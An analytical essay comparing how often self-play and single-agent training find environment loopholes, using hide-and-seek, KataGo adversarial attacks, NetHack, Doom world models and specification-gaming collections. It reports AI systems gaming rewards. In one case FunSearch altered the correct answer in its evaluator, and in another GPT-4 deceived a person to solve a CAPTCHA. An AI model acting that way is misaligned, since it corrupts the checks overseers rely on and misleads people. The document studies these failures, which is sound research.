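- KataGo's developers had added games that started from ring positions to its training. It became immune to the original attack, but a new adversary won 91% of games by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.
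- After nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train, a new adversary won 81% of games. This fell to 4% when the defender searched eight times as much before each move, although the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at a much higher search setting.
- A Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of games to a retrained version of the ring attack.

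These results also make it unclear how many weaknesses were found. The attackers in all nine rounds used a ring of stones, and the differences in its size, position and contents look minor to a human player. Yet a defender that had learned to handle the earlier versions could still lose to the next. The attacks could therefore count as one weakness, based on what a Go player would have to learn, or as many as nine, based on what the defender had to learn.

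### How the count affects the verdict

The number of loopholes in the hide-and-seek project varies widely with the definition used, if one includes the food-protection game and assumes that launching from ramps was a physics engine error.

| What counts | Behaviours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the physics engine | Ramp removal, launching from ramps | 2 |
| Behaviours the environment permits but the designers would have ruled out | The same two, box surfing, running away | 4 |
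| Behaviours the designers did not foresee | The same four, locking boxes against surfers, the corner trap | 6 |

Counting only engine errors as loopholes favours the view that long training and strong search are enough to find them without competition. This is because the definition excludes surfing, the best candidate for a loophole that needed an arms race, and because agents with no opponent have also found engine errors.

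Counting every unforeseen behaviour as a loophole makes self-play look more prone to them, because each counterstrategy is another chance to surprise the designers. But this rule would also count good play, such as the hiders' defence against surfing. Another example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win. Krakovna and colleagues place such moves on a spectrum with undesirable exploits and say that there is no objective way to separate them. Lehman and colleagues describe surprise as part of the experimenter's subjective experience. Under this rule, a designer with more foresight would record fewer loopholes from the same training runs.

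Counting reward loopholes as well would probably make single-agent optimization look worse, because designers of solo tasks often reward partial progress, such as hitting targets on a race course. A competitive game can simply reward winning. But this difference would come from how people write rewards, and it could disappear if the solo task also rewarded only success.

If opponent exploits count as loopholes, the result depends heavily on the baseline. Self-play beats training without an opponent by definition, since an agent on its own has nobody to exploit. Training against a frozen opponent is a much tougher comparison. KataGo's self-play used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor and left the ring weakness in place, while Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that found it with about 14% as much computation. The adversary could consult KataGo's network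 when planning its moves, and the researchers gave it a curriculum of increasingly strong versions to play, none of which learned in response to it.

The rule in the middle row of the table, which counts behaviour that the environment permits but the designer would have ruled out, fits the question best. It leaves the answer open because it includes surfing but also the many flaws that agents have found without a learning opponent. It also makes every count depend on the designer's intentions, which are easy to reinterpret after seeing the results. Researchers could reduce that problem by writing down before training what agents should and should not be able to do, and by having someone classify each behaviour without knowing which method produced it. For the food-protection game, they would have had to decide in advance whether a hider may push a seeker that cannot move.

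## The argument that an arms race drives exploration

The case for expecting self-play to find more environment loopholes than training on a fixed task has four premises:

1. A learning opponent keeps lowering the value of the agent's current strategy.
2. The agent therefore reaches new states simply by following reward.
3. As the opponent blocks the counters that the designer intended, more of the remaining winning moves lie in unmodeled physics, which is simulator behaviour that departs from real physics or from what the designer thought possible.
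4. When the agent comes across a loophole that wins, training reinforces it.

Leibo and colleagues argue for the claims about falling value and new states in their account of autocurricula, which covers animals and human societies as well as learning programs. They aim to explain innovation in general, so a conclusion about loopholes also depends on the claims about blocked counters and reinforcement.

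### Why the incentive to improve comes back

In a zero-sum game, one number describes the result for both sides. Let R(h, s) be the hiders' expected reward when they follow policy h and the seekers follow policy s. The hiders try to raise it and the seekers try to lower it:

maxₕ minₛ R(h, s)

The hiders' best response to a particular s is the h that maximizes R(h, s). If s stays fixed, the hiders have nothing left to learn once they find that h. When the seekers change s, the old response is usually no longer the best.

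Training improves a policy in small steps, so in practice it matters how much a small improvement pays. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, consider games in which a single rating captures an agent's skill, as chess ratings try to do. If agent v has rating f(v) and its opponent w has rating f(w), the probability that v wins is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

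where α is a positive constant. The slope of this curve, αp(1 − p), is the rate at which p increases with v's rating. It is largest when the two agents are evenly matched. For an agent that wins 99% of its games, the slope is about 4% of that maximum, and for one that wins 99.9%, it is about 0.4%. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training against a much weaker fixed opponent provides no learning signal. Self-play avoids the problem by making the agent's latest version the next opponent, which brings p back to about a half.

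An agent gains less from a loophole when it already wins most of its games. A hider that escapes a scripted seeker in 99% of its games can gain at most one percentage point by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. If the seeker learns and brings the hider's success rate down to 50%, exploiting the same flaw could raise that rate by up to 50 points.

Language models show this contrast in practice. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write questions that require a search engine and to answer them, and rewarded the writer when the answerer failed. When they froze the writer, the answerer's reward soon levelled off near 0.9 out of 1, and its accuracy on two separate sets of test questions rose and then fell. When both roles learned, the answerer's reward climbed and later dipped slightly, but its accuracy kept improving. The researchers attribute the dip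 to harder questions. The average score over seven benchmarks was 49.5 with both roles learning, 44.2 with the frozen writer and 41.5 before training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *SPIRAL* for a model that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. In self-play, it won between 50% and 53% of games against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, at all three stages they list. Against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. They interpret the rise as exploitation of a static opponent, but a model that was getting better at the games would also have won more often. At 62.5%, the model could still have won many more games, so a ceiling on the reward does not explain why training against fixed models stopped producing improvements.

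An opponent that is too strong removes the incentive as much as one that is too weak, because the slope αp(1 − p) is the same for an agent that wins 1% of its games as for one that wins 99%. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, encountered this problem when they trained simulated ants and humanoids to race, wrestle and take penalty kicks. If each agent always faced its opponent's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other could not recover. Competition was also useless at the start, because an agent that moves at random almost never scores a penalty. The researchers had to reward basic skills such as standing and walking for the first 10–15% of training, and phased this reward out as the agents improved.

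Developers can usually prevent such mismatches. Bansal and colleagues did so by choosing opponents at random from older versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a rule that favours opponents of similar strength by weighting each one by x(1 − x), where x is the agent's chance of beating it. This weight has the same form as the slope of the rating curve, so the agent mostly meets opponents against which a small improvement most increases its chance of winning. An opponent it beats half the time comes up about 25 times as often as one it beats 99% of the time. The pressure an arms race is supposed to create therefore depends on how the developer arranges the matches.

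A lone agent can also have a lasting incentive to improve if its score has no ceiling. A robot that earns a point for every metre it runs can always gain by running faster. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a two-player equivalent, in which agent v's score against opponent w is f(v) − f(w), where f is an agent's rating. The opponent's rating only shifts the score by a constant, so training against any fixed opponent, however weak, gives the same incentive. In win-or-lose games, the incentive to keep improving against a fixed opponent disappears because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Self-play therefore fixes a problem created by the scoring.

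A score with no upper limit, such as a robot's walking speed, always rewards the same thing. If every small change to the robot's gait makes it slower, the robot stops improving, even if a completely different gait would be much faster. An opponent that adapts can alter which small changes are rewarded.

### Exploration by exploitation

Reinforcement learning usually involves a trade-off between exploitation, where an agent does whatever has worked best so far, and exploration, where it tries something else and often earns less reward in the short run. Leibo and colleagues point out that an agent in a changing environment can explore without giving up reward. It keeps following its best current policy, which leads to new states because the environment has changed. They call this exploration by exploitation.

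A Go player with no opponent, who surrounds territory by lining the edge of the board, would have to play badly on purpose to see any other kind of position. An opponent blocks the player in different ways from game to game, so the player reaches unfamiliar positions just by trying to surround territory.

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea in a game called Clamity. Each agent begins as a clam larva near the centre of a grid. It can swim around, or it can settle, after which it can never move again and filters food from the water until the episode ends at step 250. A lone agent that settles at step t earns roughly

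(250 − t) × c

where c is the amount of food per step. Settling one step earlier always pays slightly more, so a series of small improvements leads the agent to settle immediately. It could do better by swimming to one of the nutrient patches more than ten steps away, but it would have to keep going in one direction for several steps with no change in what it sees.

Agents trained alone settled immediately and never found the patches. With an added curiosity reward for observations they had failed to predict, agents found the patches occasionally, especially early in training.

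Training agents together worked much better. Shells that touch each other collect no food, so agents that settled in a crowd earned nothing, while those that swam a little further did well. As the agents spread out to avoid one another, they reached the patches. Malthusian reinforcement learning adds to this pressure by running many copies of the game and sending more agents to the copies where agents have been earning the most, so successful copies become crowded. When tested alone, the trained agents still swam to the patches. Agents trained in a fixed group of 32 also found the patches, but apparently less reliably, and they eventually went back to settling immediately.

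This is good evidence that competition can break a habit that neither the game's reward nor one kind of curiosity could. It is weaker evidence about loopholes, because the designers intended agents to swim to a patch. It also doesn't show whether the rivals had to be learning agents. If a designer placed immobile clams around the starting point, a lone agent would have the same reason to swim away, at least as far as the edge of the group.

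A fixed opponent may also limit exploration by steering every game in the same direction. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared training methods for a card game. An agent trained by self-play did better than one trained only against a scripted strategy called Smart, even when Smart was the opponent in the test. The paper's hypothesis is that Smart, which always makes the same choice in the same situation, kept steering games towards positions that suited its rules, so the agent trained against it saw a narrower range of situations.

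However, Leibo and colleagues note that agents trained on researcher-designed curricula have also learned complex behaviours they could not have learned otherwise. Exploration by exploitation is therefore a reason to expect more discoveries from self-play than from a fixed task, but it doesn't favour self-play over a well-designed sequence of tasks.

### A toy model of finding a loophole

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows two ways in which competition could help. Suppose that each episode finds a particular loophole with probability q, independently of all the others. The probability that N episodes find it at least once is

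1 − (1 − q)^N

| Chance per episode (q) | Episodes (N) | Chance of finding the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁸ | About 10% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁹ | About 63% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁸ | Over 99.99% |

Competition could raise N by keeping the agent exploring for longer. Suppose an agent on a fixed task reaches the maximum reward after 10 million episodes and repeats the same behaviour for the next 90 million. It can find something new only in the first 10 million episodes, so with q = 10⁻⁹ its probability of finding the loophole is about 1%. If an adapting opponent keeps the agent trying new things for all 100 million, the probability is about 10%.

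Competition could also raise q by teaching agents the first steps toward a loophole. Surfing starts with climbing a ramp. Suppose an untrained seeker climbs a ramp in one of every 10,000 episodes, and surfs in one of every 100,000 episodes in which it climbs. Then q is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹. Seekers that have learned to use ramps to get into forts might climb a ramp in 1% of episodes. Even if the remaining steps are as unlikely as before, q rises to 10⁻⁷, and seekers would almost certainly find the loophole within 100 million episodes.

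The real seekers took longer than that, about 270 million episodes from ramp defence to surfing. If the chance of discovery was constant, the delay suggests a q of very roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹, although the published date marks when surfing became an established strategy rather than when a seeker first did it by accident. The hiders had also locked the ramps far from the forts, which gave seekers less reason to climb them. Seekers may therefore have been climbing ramps less often while they still needed to do so to discover surfing.

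The formula has no term for an opponent. A developer could raise N by giving a lone agent a harder task whenever it masters the current one, or raise q by rewarding it for climbing ramps. Experiments on evolution have compared such alternatives with real competition more directly than the hide-and-seek study did.

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, used a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. A host program must perform at least one of nine logic functions to obtain the resources it needs to reproduce. A parasite program can infect any host that shares one of its functions, and it then takes 80% of the host's processing time. Hosts can escape by evolving a function that the parasites lack. The most complex function requires nearly 20 instructions that work together precisely.

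| Conditions | Populations that evolved the most complex function |
|---|---|
| No parasites | 0 of 50 |
| Parasites that evolve along with the hosts | 17 of 50 |
| No parasites, but rewards for the eight simpler functions (an earlier study) | 23 of 50 |

The researchers also recorded how the mix of parasites changed in the runs with coevolution, then exposed new hosts to the same sequence. These parasites changed over time but did not respond to the hosts they faced. This is like recording the opponents from a self-play run and training a new agent against them. The new hosts evolved more complex functions than hosts without parasites, but less complex ones than hosts whose parasites could respond. So the sequence of challenges had some effect by itself, and parasites that could respond increased that effect.

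Rewarding the simpler functions worked at least as well as parasites did, but only because the study's designers knew which skills would be useful building blocks. Designers rarely know which skills lead to a loophole, and if they did, they would probably patch it. If competition has an advantage over rewarding a designed sequence of skills, it most likely comes from not needing this knowledge.

A strong opponent can also remove an intermediate step toward a new ability. Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, studied a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* by attaching to a particular protein on its surface. When the bacteria evolve resistance by producing less of this protein, the virus sometimes evolves the ability to use a different one. The virus evolved this ability in three of 12 populations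 that started with ordinary bacteria, and in none of 12 that started with resistant bacteria.

If the starting bacteria made no difference, all three successes would still fall in the first group about 11% of the time, so these counts are weak evidence. Direct competition between virus strains provides better support. In the population the researchers examined, the first mutation on the way to the new ability helped the virus only against ordinary bacteria, and the second helped only against resistant ones. The first mutation would therefore not have helped a virus that met resistant bacteria from the start. Even so, the ability may not have required bacteria that evolved in response to the virus. In the researchers' simulations, it evolved more often when they switched from ordinary to resistant bacteria at a preset time than when they used either kind throughout.

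### When the intended counters run out

The premise about unmodeled physics concerns the share of winning strategies that use a flaw. Suppose 100 strategies would beat the current opponent, of which 99 are intended and one uses a flaw. If the opponent learns to block 95 of the intended ones, the flaw's share rises from 1% to 20%. The flaw is no easier to find, but the agent has fewer intended strategies to settle on, so training is more likely to continue until it finds the flaw.

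The hide-and-seek results fit this argument only loosely. Of the five strategies that the agents developed after running and chasing, four used mechanics that the designers had provided, and only surfing depended on a flaw. The timing of surfing does fit the argument, since it appeared after the hiders had locked away what Baker and colleagues took to be the seekers' only tool. One case out of five shows that the process can happen, but not that it is typical.

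Agents may find intended counters more easily than flaws. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues used an arena with a single room, and agents could lock boxes but not ramps. The hiders therefore could not use their defence from the main game. They found another intended defence instead, pulling the ramp into the room with them and blocking the doorways with boxes. This also prevented surfing, because the seekers had no ramp from which to get onto a box.

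In some games, agents may not run out of intended counters in any realistic amount of training. Leibo and colleagues observe that self-play does seem able to keep producing new strategies in Go and chess, which have enormously many possible strategies. By contrast, Baker and colleagues think that hide-and-seek in its current form is unlikely to go beyond six stages. The premise is therefore most plausible for a game with few intended strategies and a complicated simulator.

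Sometimes, though, a flaw is easier to exploit than the intended mechanics, so agents can exploit it before they have exhausted the legitimate strategies. In the question-writing game that Lu and colleagues designed, the writer can win every time by asking questions that have no correct answer, which takes much less skill than writing a difficult question that has one. They anticipated this and added a check. The answerer first tries each question with the documents the writer found during its search, and the question counts only if the answerer gets it right.

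The check also had a weakness. A writer that had looked up five biographies could ask which person was born first. The answerer could work this out from the biographies, but without them it couldn't tell which people the question was about. The researchers made such questions riskier for the writer by mixing unrelated documents into the check, and got the best results with four. These loopholes are in the rules and the checking software and don't involve physics, but competition gives the writer a reason to look for them from the first question.

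### Reinforcement and neutralisation

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, with or without an opponent, so the premise about reinforcement gives self-play no advantage by itself. The premise also assumes that rewarded accidents happen close enough together for their effects to build up. In the toy model with q = 10⁻⁷, a seeker surfs by accident about once in 10 million episodes. The policy could change so much between one accident and the next that the first has no lasting effect. A stepping stone that raises q therefore helps by making the first accident more likely and by bringing later ones closer together.

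Self-play and single-agent training differ more in what happens after an agent learns to use a loophole. A lone agent can keep using it until someone patches the environment. In self-play, the opponent may find a way to stop the loophole from earning reward, as the hiders did when they prevented surfing by locking every box. The flaw remained in the simulator, so a seeker can still surf whenever its opponents leave a box unlocked.

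Neutralisation can also be incomplete. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes than a single hider, so how well hiders closed the loophole depended on the size of their team. Neutralisation may also be temporary. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through a run, the hosts ended up with much simpler functions than hosts that still had parasites. Hiders could similarly stop spending time locking boxes if seekers stopped trying to surf, and surfing would then work again.

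Neutralisation reduces how often a known loophole succeeds, which could make self-play safer in this respect. But it also brings the win rate back toward even, which restores the incentive to look for another loophole. Baker and colleagues did not see a further loophole after the hiders began locking boxes, so the hide-and-seek results don't show whether this restored incentive matters in practice.

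Neutralisation makes loopholes harder to count, because by the end of training an agent may have stopped using some of the loopholes it found. Someone who looked only at the final policies from a self-play run might see no surfing. The only visible sign of the flaw would be hiders spending their preparation time locking boxes they have no other reason to lock.

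## What agents find without an opponent

Agents do not need an opponent to find environment loopholes. Agents trained alone have found many through reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and rewards for novelty, and some of the flaws closely resemble those in hide-and-seek.

Many of the cases come from simulated evolution. Candidate solutions compete for a place in the next generation, but the program usually tests each one separately, so no candidate can block another's strategy. This kind of evolution is therefore single-agent optimization.

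### Flaws in simulators, software and a laboratory

Hiders could push ramps through walls because their simulator mishandled contact between objects, and creatures that evolved without an opponent have exploited similar errors. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, so their lowest cells could sink into the ground during one long step before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which moved the robot across the ground. In another experiment, virtual creatures that were supposed to learn to jump knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered an error that threw them into the air.

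Some flaws took very little search to find. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The score favoured low forces on the aircraft. Evolution almost immediately produced programs that created a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the programs earned nearly perfect scores. Other flaws had gone unnoticed through decades of human play. In the Atari game Q\*bert, an evolutionary method found a way to finish the first level without advancing to the second. The platforms blinked and the score kept rising, which raised the best score by such methods from around 24,000 to nearly a million.

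Agents can also exploit a learned simulator. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) built one from 10,000 games of a *Doom* scenario played by a random policy. In the scenario, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. Together they served as a copy of the game, and an evolutionary method called CMA-ES tuned a small controller inside it.

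In some games in early experiments, the controller moved in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller's movements could make it vanish, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the second network's internal state, much like a player who could read the game engine's memory.

They then varied the randomness of the learned copy, which they call its temperature.

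| Temperature | Average score in the learned copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful about it. But at a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, so almost any controller would get a high score. The gap between the two scores therefore does not measure how good the search was at finding flaws.

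Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell used evolution to configure a board of switches and transistors as an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors to prevent a conventional design. Circuits scored points for producing any measurable output, oscillating at 25 kHz and keeping a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It scored well because the score covered only 2 milliseconds of output, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, and the signals were steady enough over that time. The exploit was partly a reward loophole, since a stricter score would have stopped it, but the researchers had also overlooked what the circuit could pick up.

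Searches over computer programs also find loopholes. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that the search had found the correct answer in the evaluator's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

Agents can therefore find environment loopholes without competition, though some loopholes could still require it. For example, nobody has shown that an agent training alone would discover box surfing, which is useful only when something blocks the easier routes.

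### Novelty search in place of a rival

Kenneth Stanley had the idea for novelty search while breeding pictures on a website called Picbreeder, where users choose which images to combine and mutate. He was working from an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. Soon afterwards he had a picture of a car, which he had not set out to make. Novelty search, which he developed with Joel Lehman, has no explicit objective and selects whatever differs most from earlier results. In the usual version, the novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours found so far:

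novelty(x) = (d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)) / k

Quality-diversity methods divide the possible behaviours into cells and look for the highest-scoring behaviour in each one. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot whose designers defined the cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The designers expected the cell for 0% contact on all six feet to stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

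The humanoid that moved on its hips came from a similar search. *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which combines reinforcement learning with cells defined by how long each foot touches the ground. In one jumping gait, the feet are on the ground 30% and 22% of the time. Walking tasks usually restart when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this rule to see what would happen. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

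This is a weaker example of a loophole than the Doom controller. The researchers had deliberately removed the rule against falling, and nothing in their account suggests that the physics was wrong. The behaviour is a loophole if any unforeseen behaviour counts as one, but probably not if a loophole has to be something the designers wanted to rule out.

Novelty search can partly replace the opponent in an arms race, because a behaviour loses value once the search has recorded it. However, a designer has to decide which differences count as new. If the search sorts behaviours only by foot contact, for example, it won't reward a new way of using the hands.

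Fuchs and colleagues trained ice hockey agents one after another, withholding reward for scoring patterns that earlier agents had found. Their experiments show both the strength of this approach and its dependence on the designer's categories. In the longest run, they trained 30 agents in 48 hours on a single computer. Nineteen found a pattern that scored on at least 10% of attempts, including all of the first ten but only three of the last eleven. In an initial trial, six of the patterns matched exploits that human testers had already found.

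Some agents also scored without taking a shot. Fuchs and colleagues had not expected this, and their software did not record these strategies at first because it logged a strategy only when the agent shot the puck. A learning goalie would also have conceded these goals, which would have given it a reason to adapt whether or not anyone had defined a category for them. This is a plausible advantage of a learning opponent over novelty search, although the goalie in these experiments never learned.

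### A hallucinated Oracle

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987 with hundreds of kinds of monsters and a new layout in each game. In one research task, the agent earns a reward only for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on this task with the help of a language model. The monsters fight back, but they follow fixed rules and do not learn.

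The researchers showed the language model pairs of on-screen messages from recorded games and asked which was the better sign of progress. They trained a reward function to predict the model's choices, and added this reward to the one for finding the Oracle. The added reward is divided by the cube of the number of times a message has appeared in a game, so the second appearance gives an eighth as much as the first. This discourages the agent from repeating one action forever.

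The agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Without human demonstrations, no earlier method had made meaningful progress. When the researchers watched the games, however, they found that the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned a different way to complete the task:

1. It survived, often for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold.
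2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which caused hallucinations.
3. It approached another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked.
4. Monsters take on random appearances during a hallucination, and eventually one looked like the Oracle. The software checked only the appearance of the nearby character, so it declared the task complete.

This is strictly a reward loophole, because hallucination is an intended part of *NetHack* and the mistake was in the test for success. It is still useful evidence about search because the researchers tried several methods on the same task. An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the trick. Three methods that reward novelty, including the random network distillation used in hide-and-seek, made no meaningful progress either. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected the language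 model's reward had made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

The language model's reward probably made the first steps of the trick much more common, which raised the chance of stumbling on the rest. In tests where the goal was a high game score, agents trained only on the language model's reward killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the score. The messages that earned the most reward included two that offered the player a corpse to eat. Fighting, surviving and eating could have served as stepping stones, much as ramp climbing may have done in hide-and-seek, but without an opponent to make them worthwhile. Krakovna and colleagues had warned in 2020 that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer intended.

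Stronger search makes more loopholes reachable, but an agent doesn't always exploit them. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to the language model with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. When they changed the task so that success did not count during a hallucination, the original method still worked, though less often. The agent could learn the intended solution, and small changes in the reward determined whether it did.

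Dharna and colleagues also describe a *Minecraft* experiment at OpenAI in which agents could earn rewards through a glitch. If a player clicked on an item in the game's recipe book and quickly closed the inventory, the item appeared there, although the player had not crafted it and could not use it. The software still rewarded the agent for it. An agent that had first learned from a broad collection of human play exploited the glitch and failed to make real tools. An agent that had learned only from the first few minutes of human games did not. The researchers thought the second agent had a better grasp of basic crafting, which leads to more valuable items later. An agent with the right skills may therefore pass over a loophole that yields less reward than the intended route.

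### What the published collections can tell us

Dharna and colleagues present six cases in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in their environment, and only hide-and-seek involves competitive self-play. The others are the humanoid, the Doom controller, the evolved radio, the *StarCraft II* team that let the game's built-in AI fight for it, and a safety test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. The GPT-4 case fits poorly, because researchers had suggested hiring someone and the model was not training in the test environment.

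Lehman and colleagues have a similar section on evolution exploiting bugs in software and hardware. None of the cases under its six headings involves rivals that were evolving together. The closest is a tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents, but these were mostly conventional search programs.

Counting behaviours instead of headings changes the share from self-play. The hide-and-seek case includes running away, removing ramps and surfing on boxes, and several of Lehman and colleagues' headings also cover more than one exploit.

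| Collection | Headings | From self-play | Separate behaviours | From self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharna and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 1 (8%) | 18 | 3 (17%) |

Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020, covering both flawed rewards and flawed environments. Their article illustrates unwanted solutions with four trained agents, none of which faced a learning opponent. Only one, a walking robot that slid along the ground, exploited a simulator bug. Their example of a welcome surprise, AlphaGo's move 37, came from a system that used self-play. The researchers picked these examples to make a point, so they are weak evidence about the full list.

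These counts don't show how often agents trained by a given method find loopholes, because the collections leave out the runs that found nothing. Accounting for those runs can reverse the apparent result. Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 projects with single agents and 50 with self-play. If agents find a loophole in 2% of the single-agent projects and 10% of the self-play projects, there will be 20 single-agent cases and five self-play cases. Self-play accounts for only a fifth of the cases, even though a self-play project is five times as likely to produce one.

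Single-agent experiments are probably much more common than experiments with opponents, especially in the fields that contributed to the older collection. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution mailing lists for stories and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. It favours surprising and entertaining cases, partly because researchers have little reason to submit dull ones, such as a collision error.

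Many loopholes also never reach a published paper. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, and treat the bugs they fixed along the way as a distraction. It is hard to say whether this hides more loopholes from self-play or from training without an opponent. A self-play exploit may make a better video, but a large self-play project may also go through many private builds before anyone outside sees the agents. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they encounter surprises. This would give better numbers than anecdotes if researchers also reported how many runs had no surprises.

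### Designing a fair comparison

A fair experiment would test every training method in the same simulator, with the same planted flaws. The flaws should vary in what an agent needs to exploit them. For example, an agent can use a gap in a wall from the first episode, but it needs some skill with ramps to exploit a corner that lets a ramp through only at a certain angle. A box that an agent can ride becomes valuable once something blocks the ordinary routes.

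This variety would help explain any advantage of self-play. If self-play did better only on the corner, it probably did so by teaching useful skills along the way. If it did better only on the box, that would support the idea that opponents push agents toward flaws by blocking the intended strategies. If agents trained with self-play found every kind of flaw sooner, self-play might simply be keeping them exploring for longer.

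The four kinds of training would then share an arena, a set of possible actions and a budget of experience:

- **Fixed task:** hiders play against scripted seekers that never change, and seekers against scripted hiders.
- **Novelty reward:** agents earn rewards for new states, with several definitions of a state.
- **Designed sequence:** agents face scripted opponents that become harder in steps. The person who writes the sequence must not know where the flaws are, or the steps could lead agents to them.
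- **Self-play:** hiders and seekers learn together, and the budget includes the experience of both teams.

The simulator could detect the planted flaws automatically, for example by logging every object that passes through a wall. Before training, the researchers would set one threshold for the first use of a flaw and another for regular use, such as 10% of episodes. The log would have to cover all of training, because an opponent might neutralise a loophole before the end. Agents would probably also find unplanted flaws, which reviewers who did not know the training method could classify from recordings.

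Many random starting points are essential. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. If one method finds a certain flaw in 40% of runs and another in 60%, that is about 95 runs each, or 380 for all four. The fast version of hide-and-seek that Shacklett and colleagues built would need around 16 hours to simulate a run as long as the original. At that rate, 380 runs would take one graphics processor about 250 days, or 32 processors about eight days, plus the time to train the networks. A company could afford this easily, and so could some university groups.

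Planted flaws are limited to those designers can think of, and nobody had thought of box surfing. A good experiment would therefore also include old, unpatched versions of real simulators, with flaws that other agents have already exposed.

### The closest studies so far

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to this design, although they study written rules instead of a physical simulator. They built 72 environments, each with a set of regulations and a score. In one, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply under an airline's ticket conditions. A language model proposes a strategy in plain language, and a second model determines its consequences and score. Most of the loopholes resemble reward loopholes more than faulty physics.

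Thirty-two environments use real regulations as they stood before someone closed a known loophole. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds. The researchers gave four search methods the same number of attempts and measured the share of known loopholes each found.

| Search method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
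| Repeated sampling with no feedback | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting, with patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolution of strategies | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, with patches | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations but had no clear lead on the planted loopholes, and in the invented worlds repeated sampling beat it by about eight points. An experiment that used only planted loopholes would not have shown reinforcement learning's advantage on real regulations. The figures for real regulations should be read with caution, because the loopholes are public knowledge and the model may have read about them. Sampling from the model without further training found more than half of these loopholes.

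Another language model judged whether each strategy matched a known loophole, and it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs. But the counting rule favours methods that produce long, wide-ranging plans, because a single strategy can match many loopholes at once. One airline plan combined several tricks, such as booking a cheaper flight with a stop at the real destination and skipping the last leg, and it got credit for nine of the ten known loopholes.

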